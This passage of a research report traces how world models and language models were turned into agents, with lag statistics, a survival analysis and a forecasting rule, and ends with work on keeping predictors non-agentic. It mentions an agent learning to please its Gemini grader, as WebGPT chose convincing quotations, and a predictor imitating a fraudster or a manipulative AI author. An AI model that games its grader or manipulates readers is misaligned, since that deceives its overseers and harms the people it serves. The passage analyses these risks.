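VPT had used the same recordings plus 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos from YouTube, over 100 times as much data as Dreamer 4. The comparison somewhat favors Dreamer 4, because it accepts instructions and VPT does not. For the test, people supplied the long-range plan, a fixed list of 25 subtasks from cutting wood to mining diamonds, and Dreamer 4 learned to carry out the steps. When the developers removed the task input from the imitation agent built on the world model, its success rate for an iron pickaxe fell from 16.9% to 0.1%. It still made a stone pickaxe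 in 38.4% of episodes, while VPT never made one. A later version of VPT obtained diamonds, but only after 194,000 hours of practice in the game itself.

The diamond agent learned from recordings with all the actions labelled. In a separate experiment, the developers trained the world model on all 2,541 hours of video but included the matching actions for only some of them. They scored how accurately it predicted the results of actions, where 0% matched a model trained without actions and 100% matched one trained with all of them. With 100 hours of actions, it scored 85% on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. With 10 hours, it scored 53% and 75%.

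The model could also apply what it had learned about actions to new surroundings. Its training video had action labels only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, and the video of two other regions, with different blocks and colours, was unlabelled. Its predictions of the effects of actions in those regions reached about 76% and 80% on the same two measures. If this holds for real footage, a developer could train a simulator mostly on ordinary video and record only a small amount of data for each type of robot. The experiment tested only predictions, and nobody trained an agent in the versions with few labels.

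Dreamer 4's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and the items in a player's inventory sometimes blur or change. Both faults matter for the task of getting diamonds, because an agent has to keep track of its tools for 20 minutes.

### Agents inside Genie 3

Before announcing Genie 3 on 5 August 2025, DeepMind used it to test SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions in video games. Researchers gave SIMA goals, and SIMA sent movement commands to Genie 3, which generated the results without receiving the goals (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The test did not train SIMA, whose weights stayed the same. But Ball and Spencer, in *Genie 3*, present an unlimited supply of training environments as the main reason for building such models.

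Training followed within 100 days. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 13 November, is a version of the Gemini language model that receives screen images and writes keyboard and mouse commands as text. Its developers trained it first on recorded human play, then with RL on tasks that a program could check. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) also reports tests of ordinary Gemini models in ten of the training environments. Even after considerable work on the prompts, the small model that SIMA 2 is built on completed 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, while SIMA 2 came close to human players. A language model's general knowledge was therefore of little use for controlling a game character until training connected it to actions.

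SIMA 2 had never practised in realistic worlds, but when the developers placed it in Genie 3's streets and landscapes, it could find its way to places they named. They then had it practise there:

1. Genie 3 generates an urban scene, and SIMA 2 receives a task, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop.
2. SIMA 2 sends commands, and Genie 3 generates the view that results from each one.
3. A separate Gemini model rates the recording of the attempt from 0 to 100, following written criteria. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
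4. The developers train SIMA 2 on the rated attempts and repeat the process.

Genie 3 provides no state data to show whether the agent has reached the lollipop, so Gemini has to judge from the video. The agent's scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. The developers had kept the tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom, out of the training, but scores rose on most of those too.

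The tests in new scenes show that SIMA 2 had not just memorised the old ones, but the measured progress could still reflect errors in Gemini's ratings, which were used both to train the agent and to evaluate it. An agent trained this way may learn to produce videos that Gemini rates highly, as WebGPT learned to choose quotations that people found convincing. The developers reduced this risk by adjusting the rating criteria to agree with human preferences on a small set of recordings. The video game ASKA provided a better check. SIMA 2 improved there by the same method, and when people then gave the improved agent instructions themselves, it built a shelter within an hour, which the original version could not do.

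Most of the Genie 3 tasks involved walking to something, which puts few demands on physics and memory. SIMA 2 did not learn to handle objects delicately in Genie 3, and its developers did not test whether the practice would help a robot.

### The Waymo World Model

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, announced a simulator built on Genie 3 on 6 February 2026, six months after Genie 3's release. By then, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, but they had rarely encountered hazards such as tornadoes or escaped lions. Genie 3 had learned about such things from ordinary video. Waymo trained it further to generate lidar readings, which measure distances with laser light, along with camera images, so that the driving software would receive the same kinds of input in simulation as on the road.

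An engineer can control the simulation by changing the car's actions, rearranging the road and other traffic, or describing a change in words. By changing the car's actions, Waymo can test whether a car that gave way in a recorded drive could safely have gone ahead. Older methods that reconstruct a scene from camera footage fail when the simulated car strays far from the recorded route, because the cameras never recorded the view from there. The new model generates the missing view, but that part of the scene is a guess.

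It is unclear how much Waymo trains its driving software in this simulator. The company's announcement says that the simulations prepare the software for rare situations and provide a stricter safety benchmark, but does not describe a training method. By that account, the simulator is for testing an agent that already works. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), however, reports that the software will train on the simulated cases.

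A simulator's wrong predictions can do more damage in training than in testing. If a simulated lion behaves oddly in a test, Waymo's engineers may misjudge one situation, but if the car trains on thousands of such lions, RL will adapt its driving to their odd behaviour.

### Robots that plan, copy or practise with video models

V-JEPA 2 uses a video model for planning and never generates a picture. The planner turns a photograph of the goal into a compressed description, e_goal. It then predicts the description that would follow each candidate sequence of H actions, ê_(t+H), and looks for the sequence with the smallest sum of absolute differences between the two descriptions:

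C = ‖ê_(t+H) − e_goal‖₁

The model was tested on real robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%, but it needed photographs of the intermediate steps. It took 16 seconds to choose an action, compared with four minutes for a planner that used Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia.

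Later results in simulation were worse. In *LaLa-World*, published in October 2026, Song, Gu and colleagues tested the version of V-JEPA 2 that predicts the results of actions. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen it had not trained on, the model succeeded in 15.6% of reaching tasks and 34.4% of placing tasks. Their own model, LaLa-World, succeeded in 40.6% and 46.9%, though each figure has a standard error of six to nine percentage points.

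LaLa-World converts every action into words, such as "move 2 left and 4 up", so a single model can learn from different robots, simulated tasks and captioned videos. Song and colleagues compared it with a model that was trained on the same data but plans by generating images. LaLa-World was 13.9 times faster and took a sixth of the resources to train, yet the two planned about equally well, which suggests that generating images adds little when choosing actions.

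In February 2026, Nvidia researchers presented DreamZero, which works without a planner. They trained a pretrained video generator with 14 billion parameters to predict the coming video and the robot's actions together. The robot carries out the predicted actions, observes the result and predicts again, about seven times a second. Nvidia reported that on real robots, DreamZero did more than twice as well in unfamiliar tasks and surroundings as controllers built from vision-language models. Like the Go network of 2014, the video generator was turned into an agent by acting on its top prediction. DreamZero gets its goals from a written instruction and from the people who operated the robots in its training data.

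World-Gymnast, also from February 2026, applies imagination training to robots. A policy practises inside a video world model, and a vision-language model judges whether each generated attempt succeeded. On real robot arms, the trained policy succeeded up to 18 times as often as one trained by imitation, and up to twice as often as one trained in a conventional simulator. The 18-fold figure depends heavily on the baseline, since a rise from 2% to 36%, for example, would be an 18-fold improvement. The comparison with the conventional simulator is more informative because it sets a learned simulator against a hand-built one. It suggests that for some tasks, the video model's errors do less harm than the hand-built simulator's differences from reality.

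### Plausible videos that make bad plans

A more direct way to use a video generator is to ask it for a video of the task being done, then work out which actions would produce that video. Ziakas, Bar and Russo (2026), in *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models*, tested this in two simulated tasks. In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, and in Wall it has to find its way around a wall. They gave the Wan generator a picture of the start and one of the goal, and a second network inferred the actions between frames. The figures below are for the shortest version of each task:

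| Method | Push-T | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the generated video | 0% | 30% |
| Follow it after fine-tuning the generator on 100 examples | 10% | 40% |
| Follow a video of an expert | 52% | 100% |
| Plan with a small world model, without video | 74% | 92% |
| Correct the fine-tuned video with that world model | 80% | 94% |

Objects in the generated videos sometimes blurred or jumped from place to place, which no actions could have produced. Better videos would not have been enough for Push-T, where even a real expert's video led to success only about half the time, because inferring the right push from two frames is difficult. With the world model's corrections, the video helped slightly, but the gain over planning without video was only three successes out of 50 attempts in Push-T and one out of 50 in Wall.

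In these tests the videos were visibly wrong. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina et al., November 2026) shows that convincing videos can also mislead a planner. In one example, a robot arm has to move its tip to a target. One model generates a sharp video in which the tip reaches the target exactly, but the real arm misses when it carries out the action. A second model generates a blurred arm with a faint duplicate, yet the planner that uses this model picks the best action available.

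Kim and colleagues judge a world model by its regret, which is the value lost by following the planner instead of taking the best action:

Regret = E[ μ(x, a*) − Σ π(a|x) · μ(x, a) ]

Here μ(x, a) is the true average value of action a in scene x, a* is the best action, and π(a|x) is the probability that the planner takes a. Regret is scaled so that the best action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average. If the best push is worth 0.9, a random push averages 0.4, and the chosen push is worth 0.6, the planner loses 0.3 where a random push would lose 0.5 on average, so its regret is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

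Kim and colleagues' tasks include kicking a simulated ball in a gusty wind, moving a block with a simulated arm, and pushing blocks on a table, in simulation and on real video. In each task, the policy that produced the training data had a default action. The researchers varied how often the policy took a different action, from 25% of clips down to 0.5%. Most tests used a small video model with 28 million parameters, which they trained many times.

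In the simulated table task, the sharpness and accuracy of a model's videos had almost no relation to the quality of its decisions (a correlation of about −0.03). The 22% of decisions whose videos had the highest image quality were worse than the rest, with an average regret of 0.49 compared with 0.26. Kim and colleagues do not say exactly why, but a likely reason is that a model generates its best images for actions that were common in its training data. Here that was the default action, which was usually wrong.

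### A certificate for trusting a world model

The remedy starts with a test that Kim and colleagues call a certificate. It compares the planner with each alternative action b:

Certificate = (predicted advantage over b) − ε · ‖α_b − α_π‖

The number ε is the model's typical error on recordings held out of its training. Each α is the rate at which a policy takes an action divided by that action's rate in the data, so it is large when the policy often takes an action that is rare in the data. If the planner always takes an action that makes up a share p of the clips, and b makes up a share q, the last factor is √(1/p + 1/q).

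Suppose the model predicts that the chosen action has an advantage of 0.3 over the default action, which appears in half the clips, and ε is 0.05. If the chosen action appears in a quarter of the clips, the certificate is 0.3 − 0.05 × 2.4, or about 0.18, and the planner can go ahead. If it appears in only 1% of the clips, the certificate is 0.3 − 0.05 × 10.1, or about −0.2, and the planner should not rely on the prediction. The certificate is lower for actions that are rare in the clips, and it does not depend on the quality of the video.

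Kim and colleagues build four steps around this test and call the whole procedure CURE:

1. **Certify.** Accept the planner if no alternative beats it by more than a small tolerance, after allowing for error and thin data.
2. **Upweight.** Also train versions of the model that give more weight to rare actions, and keep the version with the best certificate.
3. **Rollout.** If the leading actions are too close to separate, generate more videos of each and consider more candidates.
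4. **Explore.** If the data hardly contain the actions in question, carry them out in reality, record the results and retrain.

Decisions that passed the certificate in the simulated table task had an average regret of 0.06, and the rest 0.38. The test also worked on CogVideoX-2B, a pretrained video generator about 70 times larger, where the figures were 0.016 and 0.245. CURE as a whole reduced regret most where the data were thinnest. The averages below cover four of the tasks:

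| Share of clips with other actions | Standard model | CURE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Which step reduced regret depended on how common other actions were in the training data. When they made up 5% of the data in the table task, reweighting the data cut regret from 0.25 to 0.14. At 0.5%, reweighting did almost nothing, and neither did considering 128 candidate actions instead of 16, because the model had no basis for comparing them. Adding 300 new recordings of the missing actions cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29, while adding 300 clips recorded with the old policy only cut it to 0.38.

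Kim and colleagues also tried planners that predict video and actions together, as DreamZero does. These planners had regrets of 0.85, 0.79 and 0.46 at the three levels of data, far worse than CURE's. The results are weak evidence about DreamZero itself, which starts from a model 500 times larger and learns from varied robot data instead of one repeated action. But they suggest that the variety of the data matters a great deal for this approach.

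The certificate is also strict. In the table task, it accepted 37% of decisions when the data were most varied and 4% when they were least varied, so a robot that acted only on certified decisions would spend most of its time waiting. The planner in these tests chose one action for a whole clip. An agent that makes thousands of choices in a row, as in Minecraft, soon reaches situations the data do not cover, and the certificate has not been tested under those conditions.

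Calculating it also requires knowing how often each action appears in the training data. A robot maker that trains a video model on its own recordings knows this, but a customer who rents a finished simulator such as Genie 3 does not. The customer can only find out whether the simulator's predictions can support a decision by trying some of the actions in the real world.

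## How long the lags were and what set them

An agent was already acting inside Genie 3 when Google DeepMind announced the model, as SiliconANGLE reported that day. The 2015 Atari frame predictor also helped steer a player from the start, but more than four years passed before a learned model produced the best Atari player. The table gives these lags and five others, in months from the predictor's publication or release. A dash means no agent built on the predictor has clearly reached the milestone.

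| Predictor | Date | First demonstration | Competitive use | Routine deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go move network | December 2014 | 0 | 10 | – |
| Atari frame predictor | July 2015 | 0 | 52 | – |
| Racing-game model in *World Models* | March 2018 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 19 | 29 | – |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 0 | 6 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | under 1 | 2 | 25 |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | 0 | – | – |

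The lags for GPT-3 and PaLM both end with the ReAct paper of October 2022. Its main tests used PaLM, but Yao and colleagues report in a footnote that a later version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, did better. The 25 months for GPT-4 end with Anthropic's evidence about its own Claude models, so they measure how long this kind of model, rather than GPT-4 itself, took to reach ordinary work. Waymo had a simulator based on Genie 3 within six months, but the cars tested in it could already drive.

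The two-month lag for GPT-4 is based on a single game. In *SPRING*, Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play Crafter, a simpler relative of Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe. Hand-written code turned each screen into a short list of nearby objects and the player's health. GPT-4 first extracted advice from the scientific paper that introduced the game. Then, before every move, it answered nine fixed questions, ending with which action to take.

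GPT-4 scored 27.3%, compared with 14.5% for Dreamer 3 after a million steps of practice and 50.5% for human experts. This score favours achieving many different things at least occasionally. GPT-4's average reward was 12.3 and Dreamer 3's was 11.7, a difference within the margin of error. The result meets the definition of competitive use, but it covers only one game, the rivals' practice was capped, and programmers supplied GPT-4's vision.

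### How much depends on the dates

Go shows how far a lag can move when the starting point changes:

| Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Move predictor in the program CrazyStone, 2007 | Already guiding that program's search | 0 |
| Sutskever and Nair's network, 2008 | Fan Hui match, October 2015 | about 7 years |
| AlexNet, September 2012 | Fan Hui match, October 2015 | 37 months |
| Maddison and colleagues' network, December 2014 | Fan Hui match, October 2015 | 10 months |
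| Maddison and colleagues' network, December 2014 | Public announcement, January 2016 | 13 months |

CrazyStone belongs in the table because, as Maddison and colleagues explain, it was among the strongest programs of its time and used a learned predictor to decide which moves to search. That predictor was right only 35% of the time, so it would have played badly alone, but it could still reduce the time the search spent on hopeless moves.

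The last two rows differ because DeepMind played the match in private and announced it later. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) gives the match dates as 5 to 9 October 2015, and the announcement is dated 27 January 2016. For more than three months, people outside the company who were tracking progress would have thought that professional players were still stronger than any program.

The right starting point depends on the question. The 10-month lag is relevant to when a working move predictor will beat professionals, while the three years from AlexNet are relevant to when a breakthrough in image recognition will change game-playing.

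The lag for Atari could also be counted as zero instead of 52 months, since Oh and colleagues tested their predictor for control in the paper that introduced it. Researchers continued that line of work during the 52 months by changing what the model predicted. The paper ended with a plan to predict rewards as well as frames, and in 2017 Junhyuk Oh and two of the same colleagues published a model of that kind, the value prediction network. Schrittwieser and colleagues call such networks perhaps the closest precursor to MuZero.

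For language models, the lag is hard to measure because it can be counted from the end of training or from release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, so the lag to competitive use is nine months from the end of training but two from release. When a company trains a model to act before releasing it, the lag from release is zero, however long the work took.

### Are the lags shrinking?

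The column for competitive use gives only weak evidence that lags have shortened, even though it has 52 months near the top and 2 near the bottom. Among the six completed cases, the later predictor had the shorter lag in 10 of the 15 possible pairs. If lags were unrelated to dates, a result at least this favourable to the later predictors would occur about 23% of the time.

Genie 3 further weakens the case that lags have shortened. It has gone 16 months without clear competitive use, which is already longer than four of the earlier predictors took. With Genie 3 included, the later predictor was faster in 10 pairs and slower in 9, and two pairs are undecided. The lag to first demonstration can't show a decline either, because it was already zero in 2014, and there is only one figure for routine deployment, which isn't enough to show a trend.

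Some lags may still get shorter. ReAct appeared 29 months after GPT-3 but six months after PaLM, and it worked with both. Much of GPT-3's lag was time spent inventing and testing a good agent loop, which anyone with the next language model can copy in an afternoon. The lag may not shorten for a new kind of predictor, which may need its own method, as the Atari models did.

Agents may also reach a given level of reliability sooner because the models inside them are improving faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures of ability clearly accelerated at about the time of the first reasoning models in 2024, but notes that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are hard to check.

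### Forgotten and unfinished cases

The seven predictors are not a random sample. People are more likely to remember a move predictor that became part of AlphaGo than a good crop-yield predictor that nobody used to control a tractor. A list made by working backwards from well-known agents includes only predictors that were converted, so it makes conversion look more certain and faster than it is.

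Such a list can also make lags seem to shrink when they haven't, because it leaves out recent predictors that have yet to become agents. Suppose that every predictor takes one, two, three, four or five years to become an agent, with equal probability, and that this never changes. By December 2026, all the predictors from 2020 have become agents, after an average of three years. Of the predictors from December 2024, only those that took one or two years have become agents, after an average of a year and a half.

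Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they handle it with survival analysis. An unfinished case counts as "at least this long" instead of dropping out of the data. The usual formula, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, gives the share of predictors still unconverted after time t:

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

The product runs over every time up to t at which a conversion occurred. Here dᵢ is the number of conversions at that time and nᵢ is the number of predictors not yet converted just before it.

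For competitive use, the calculation starts with seven predictors. One succeeds at once, so the estimated share that has not yet succeeded is 6/7. Successes at 2, 6 and 10 months multiply this share by 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4, leaving 43% after month 10. Genie 3 leaves the calculation at 16 months, counted as neither a success nor a failure. With two predictors left, the share falls to 21% at 29 months and to zero at 52. The median lag is 10 months, when the share first drops below half. Excluding Genie 3 entirely would have given a median of 8 months.

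With so few cases, the median is very uncertain. If the six completed lags were independent random draws, there would be a 3% chance that all of them fell on the same side of the true median (2 × ½⁶), so a 97% interval for the median runs from 0 to 52 months. The real uncertainty is larger, because GPT-3 and PaLM share an end date and the cases are not a random sample.

The formula also assumes that a case goes unfinished for reasons unrelated to how long it would have taken. That is doubtful when a newer model replaces an older one. On 27 October 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presented a successor to Genie 3 with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human motion. Researchers who wanted to train agents in Genie 3 will probably switch, so Genie 3 may never reach competitive use, however suitable it was. Statisticians call this kind of replacement a competing risk.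 GPT-3 was also replaced before it could do ordinary work as an agent.

Some predictors will never become agents, much as some patients never relapse. A "cure model" estimates the size of that group along with the lags of the rest. No formula can recover predictors that were left off the list, though. To avoid such omissions, researchers can list predictors when they are released, before anyone knows which will become agents, and then follow all of them.

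### Recommendations, proteins and weather

The table leaves out predictors from outside games and robotics, such as YouTube's recommendation system. In September 2016, Google engineers described how one of its networks predicted which video a person would watch next and a second ranked the candidates by expected viewing time. The system was already in routine use, choosing what to show people, so there was no lag between publication and deployment.

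The engineers faced the same problem as with the courier firm's records, because a recommender's data mostly show what people do with the videos it already recommends. They trained on every viewing, including those that began on other websites, so that new videos could be recommended too. In December 2018, 27 months later, Google researchers described a version trained with RL to raise long-term viewing. It corrected for earlier recommenders' influence on the data by giving more weight to choices they had rarely made. Both steps were easy to justify commercially, since a bad suggestion does little harm and the viewer's response arrives within minutes.

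Researchers quickly put AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, into a loop, but they took longer to close it. DeepMind released the code in July 2021, and within three months researchers had built it into programs that design proteins. Such a program proposes a sequence of amino acids, has AlphaFold predict the shape, scores the shape against the target, changes the sequence and repeats. The programs needed no new data on actions, because AlphaFold's input, the amino acid sequence, is what a designer can change.

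Many of the early designs failed in the laboratory. The search had found sequences that AlphaFold rated highly but that did not behave well as real proteins. Ha and Schmidhuber had the same problem with their controller. In 2022 a second network, ProteinMPNN, fixed some of the failed designs by choosing new sequences for the same shapes. By October 2024, BindCraft was using AlphaFold 2 to search for proteins that bind to a chosen target, and between 10% and 100% of its designs worked, depending on the target.

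Most of these programs are still tools because they don't meet the definition of an agent. They act only inside the computer, and people order the proteins, test them and decide what to try next. A laboratory test takes days or weeks, so removing people from the process saves little time, as one would expect from Gwern's argument about reviewers.

Machine-learned weather models went into routine use for prediction without being turned into goal-directed agents. DeepMind's GraphCast, published in December 2022, could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute and was usually more accurate than the best conventional model. In February 2025, 26 months later, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began routinely running its own machine-learned model alongside its physics-based one.

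Nobody can turn GraphCast into an agent that controls the weather, because there are no ways to change the weather apart from marginal methods such as cloud seeding. The records it learned from also contain no actions. A program can use GraphCast's forecasts to charge batteries before a calm day, but it controls only the batteries. Like the person deciding whether to take an umbrella in Kleinberg and colleagues' example, the program needs only a forecast.

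### What caused the delays

The Atari research comes closest to isolating a cause, because the planning method was ready before the frame predictor. In 2014, a year before the predictor, four of its five developers and another colleague planned with the game's own emulator, which predicts perfectly, and trained a fast network on the results. Oh and colleagues report that the network beat DQN in several games.

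The predictor was also accurate enough for looking one step ahead. In Qbert, the player averaged 8,238 points when Oh and colleagues used the predictor to guide exploration and 7,969 when they used the emulator instead. But the predictor lacked accuracy over dozens of steps, a problem MuZero eventually avoided by predicting rewards and values instead of pictures.

Language agents had a similar problem with reliability. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a job. To go from succeeding half the time to succeeding 99% of the time, its 50% time horizon has to grow by a factor of 69, or about six doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every five months, that takes 30 months. So a dependable service can arrive two and a half years after an impressive demonstration, even if it requires no new ideas.

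*SPRING* gives a rough idea of how much the predictor and the scaffold each contributed, since Wu and colleagues removed one part at a time:

| Version | Average reward in Crafter |
|---|---|
| Full system with GPT-4 | 12.3 |
| Same scaffold with GPT-3.5 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4 with one question per move instead of nine | 2.4 |
| GPT-4 without information about the game | 0.5 |
| Random play | 2.1 |

The system needed both GPT-4 and the scaffold. With GPT-3.5, the same scaffold did little better than chance, so it would have looked like a failure a few months earlier. GPT-4 also did badly without the scaffold, when asked only for its next move. GPT-4 took its developers years to build, but outsiders had a working scaffold within two months of its release.

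Whether the training data included actions explains some of the other differences. Records of Go games consist entirely of moves, so the 2014 network could play immediately. GPT-3 needed human demonstrations before it could use a web browser. But the Atari recordings included every action, and that case was still the slowest in the table. Having actions in the data makes a first demonstration of an agent easy but doesn't solve the problem of long predictions.

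Feedback that is easy to get helps an agent outperform the people whose behavior it learned from. A game of Go has a clear winner and tests can check code, but Genie 3 has no built-in score. This may be one reason nobody has yet shown that an agent trained in Genie 3 is better than one trained in other ways.

Computing power mattered most when an agent had to consult its predictor many times before each move. AlphaGo ran its networks inside a search and, according to Silver and Hassabis, made extensive use of Google's cloud computers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents is growing by a factor of 4.6 a year, compared with 2.6 for computing capacity as a whole. If that continued, a method that needs 80 times as much computing per task as today's agents could be used as widely in about three years as they are now.

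Demand explains little of the variation within the table, because somebody wanted an agent in every case. Clark and Storkey already described a Go program that would use pattern recognition to discard most moves and look-ahead search to evaluate the rest. The Atari researchers wanted better players throughout the 52 months. Demand matters more for predictors outside the table. Hardly anyone tries to convert a predictor when there is nothing to control, or when getting a person's approval adds little to the work.

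### What conversion costs

If conversion were as expensive as training the predictor, only a few companies could do it, and they would have to plan for it. An early estimate suggests that it was far cheaper. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed methods of improving a finished model, such as better prompts, access to tools and agent scaffolds. They expressed each benefit as a compute-equivalent gain,

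gain = C′ / C

where C is the computing used to train the model and C′ is the computing that would have produced the same improvement through a larger training run.

For example, one method of checking mathematical reasoning raised a model's score by about 8 percentage points. A model trained with 200 times as much computing scored 20 points higher. If each doubling of computing adds the same number of points, the method was worth 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the computing. Most of the methods were worth more than 5 times, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original:

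| Method | Gain | Extra training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT's web browsing | over 13 times | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Toolformer, which uses a calculator, search and other tools | over 20 times | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | over 26 times | 0.05% | 200 times |
| LATS, an agent that writes code | over 10 times | none | about 80 times |

Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing for GPT-4's training cost around $50 million. One per cent of that is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000, so thousands of organisations could afford such work if they had access to the model. These figures exclude labour. The method of checking mathematics needed 800,000 human judgements, which would take about 1,100 hours even at five seconds each.

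The gains from conversion are much less certain than its low cost. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their numbers from papers by researchers who had reason to choose flattering tests. One of their calculations gives a gain of 1.2 million, which they consider implausible. The measure also does not work for many agents. A bare language model cannot open a web page however much text it was trained on, so no larger training run would match a scaffold that opens one for it.

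Later publications mostly repeated these results. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) restates both figures without new measurements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that such methods add a further threefold efficiency gain each year. It also notes that nearly all the methods in the 2023 review dated from 2022 and 2023, which is too short a period to establish a trend.

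Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimates that the training that produced o1 improved results on science and mathematics tests about as much as 10 times the computing would have, with a plausible range from 1 to 100 times. Roughly half of that gain, in multiplicative terms, came from letting the model reason for longer. The gains were largest where answers are easy to check, and about a tenth of the tests showed almost none. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cautions that any such multiplier can depend on the size of the model, so a gain may seem to grow over the years only because people measure it on larger models.

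Training a predictive model to act takes more computing than it did in 2023. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models it examined probably needed less than 20% more training computing, which is still many times the earlier 1%. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that companies had scaled up reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Writing a scaffold is still a small project, but training a leading model to act is now a large one, done mostly by the company that owns the weights.

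### A forecasting rule

Someone who wants to predict how soon a new predictor will become an agent could proceed as follows:

1. **Check that conversion is possible.** Ask whether anyone can change the thing being predicted, and whether the predictor takes those changes as input. If there is nothing to change, as with the weather, expect the predictor to remain a forecaster.
2. **Expect a demonstration almost at once.** Six of the seven predictors drove an agent within a month. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a standard correction for small samples, gives a probability of 7/9, or 78%.
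3. **Start from 10 months for competitive use.** The middle half of the estimated distribution runs from 2 to 29 months. Choose a shorter time if feedback is cheap and a few steps are enough, and a longer one if the agent needs accurate predictions far ahead or data on actions that nobody has recorded.
4. **For routine deployment, work from reliability.** The single figure of 25 months is too little to go on. For language agents, a better estimate is

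lag = D · log₂(H_needed / H_now)

where H is the 50% time horizon and D is its doubling time. Suppose a new agent has a horizon of 30 minutes, and an employer wants two-hour jobs done with 80% success. With a constant chance of failure per minute, that requires a horizon of about 6.2 hours, or 3.6 doublings. The lag is 18 months if the horizon doubles every five months and 25 months if it doubles every seven. The improvement would come from later models and better training, so the formula does not apply to a predictor that nobody updates.

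The probabilities in steps 2 and 3 apply only to predictors that somebody is trying to convert, because the sample contains no others. Step 4 is probably too optimistic for work without clear instructions or automatic checks, as OpenAI's results on its own research tasks suggest.

A forecaster outside the companies should also allow for delays in disclosure, since the public learned only later about AlphaGo's first victory over a professional and the first tests of GPT-4 as an agent.

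## Predictors designed to stay non-agentic, 2022 to 2026

While developers were turning language models into agents, other researchers asked how to get useful work from a very capable predictor without giving it goals of its own. Earlier work on oracle AI mostly assumed a system rewarded for its answers. A language model trained only to predict text gets no such reward, so these researchers worried about somewhat different dangers.

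### Language models as simulators

In September 2022, a researcher writing as janus published *Simulators*, an essay on how to think about models such as GPT-3. In it, janus argued that such a model is a simulator rather than an agent, an oracle or a tool, and called the characters it produces simulacra. The essay compared the model to the laws of physics, which have no goals even though people with goals exist in a world that follows them. Similarly, a language model can continue a text as a doctor, a liar or a chess player would. In janus's view, a simulator can produce characters with any goal, and only the model's ability limits how well they pursue it.

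The argument depends on how the model learned. In training, a program scores each prediction against a word that somebody has already written, so the model can't improve its score by steering the text towards something easier to predict. Training therefore gives it no direct incentive to influence anything.

This view explains why a prompt was enough to make PaLM act towards a goal in the ReAct experiments. It also shows why a simulator without goals can still be unsafe. If a prompt makes a fraudster the most likely author, an accurate simulator will write what a fraudster would write, and a scaffold that runs that text as commands will carry out the fraud.

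### The likeliest author may be another AI

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) proposed using such a predictor for difficult work by describing a situation in which somebody has already done the work and having the model predict the result. For example, a prompt might describe a world in which researchers have spent many years on AI safety, and end with the title of their best paper.

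The main danger they saw is that the predictor may attribute the paper to an AI. If that AI would have harmful goals, an accurate prediction reproduces what it would write, including anything meant to manipulate the reader. Suppose the predictor expects AI to write 10% of the papers in some future year. The prompt asks for a paper so good that only one human paper in 1,000 would match it, but one AI paper in ten would. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an AI author is

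0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 92%

If the prompt asks only for a paper of a quality that one in ten human papers and one in five AI papers reach, the figure falls to 18%. Harder requests are therefore more dangerous.

Hubinger and colleagues suggested writing prompts that describe a world with less advanced AI, for instance by giving an early date or mentioning a worldwide halt to AI development. They also suggested requesting only work that very capable people could do. But a model that has learned to recognise prompts may treat a false date as a sign that somebody is prompting it rather than as a fact about the world. Early dates also become less helpful as requests get harder, because fewer people at that time could have done the work.

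### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor can also influence the world through its forecasts. The counterfactual oracle, proposed in 2017, avoided this by rewarding only forecasts that nobody reads. Hubinger and colleagues considered the same problem for language models. The problem is worst when several different forecasts would each come true if made.

Suppose that a candidate's chance of winning an election depends on a widely trusted forecast. If the published figure is 40% or lower, volunteers give up and the real chance falls to 10%. If it is 60% or higher, donors join in and the real chance rises to 90%. Between those figures, the real chance rises evenly from 10% to 90%. A forecast q is a fixed point if publishing it makes it correct, or

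q = f(q)

where f(q) is the real chance after publication. There are three such points:

| Published forecast | Real chance | Fixed point? | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Yes | 0.09 |
| 30% | 10% | No | 0.13 |
| 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| 70% | 90% | No | 0.13 |
| 90% | 90% | Yes | 0.09 |

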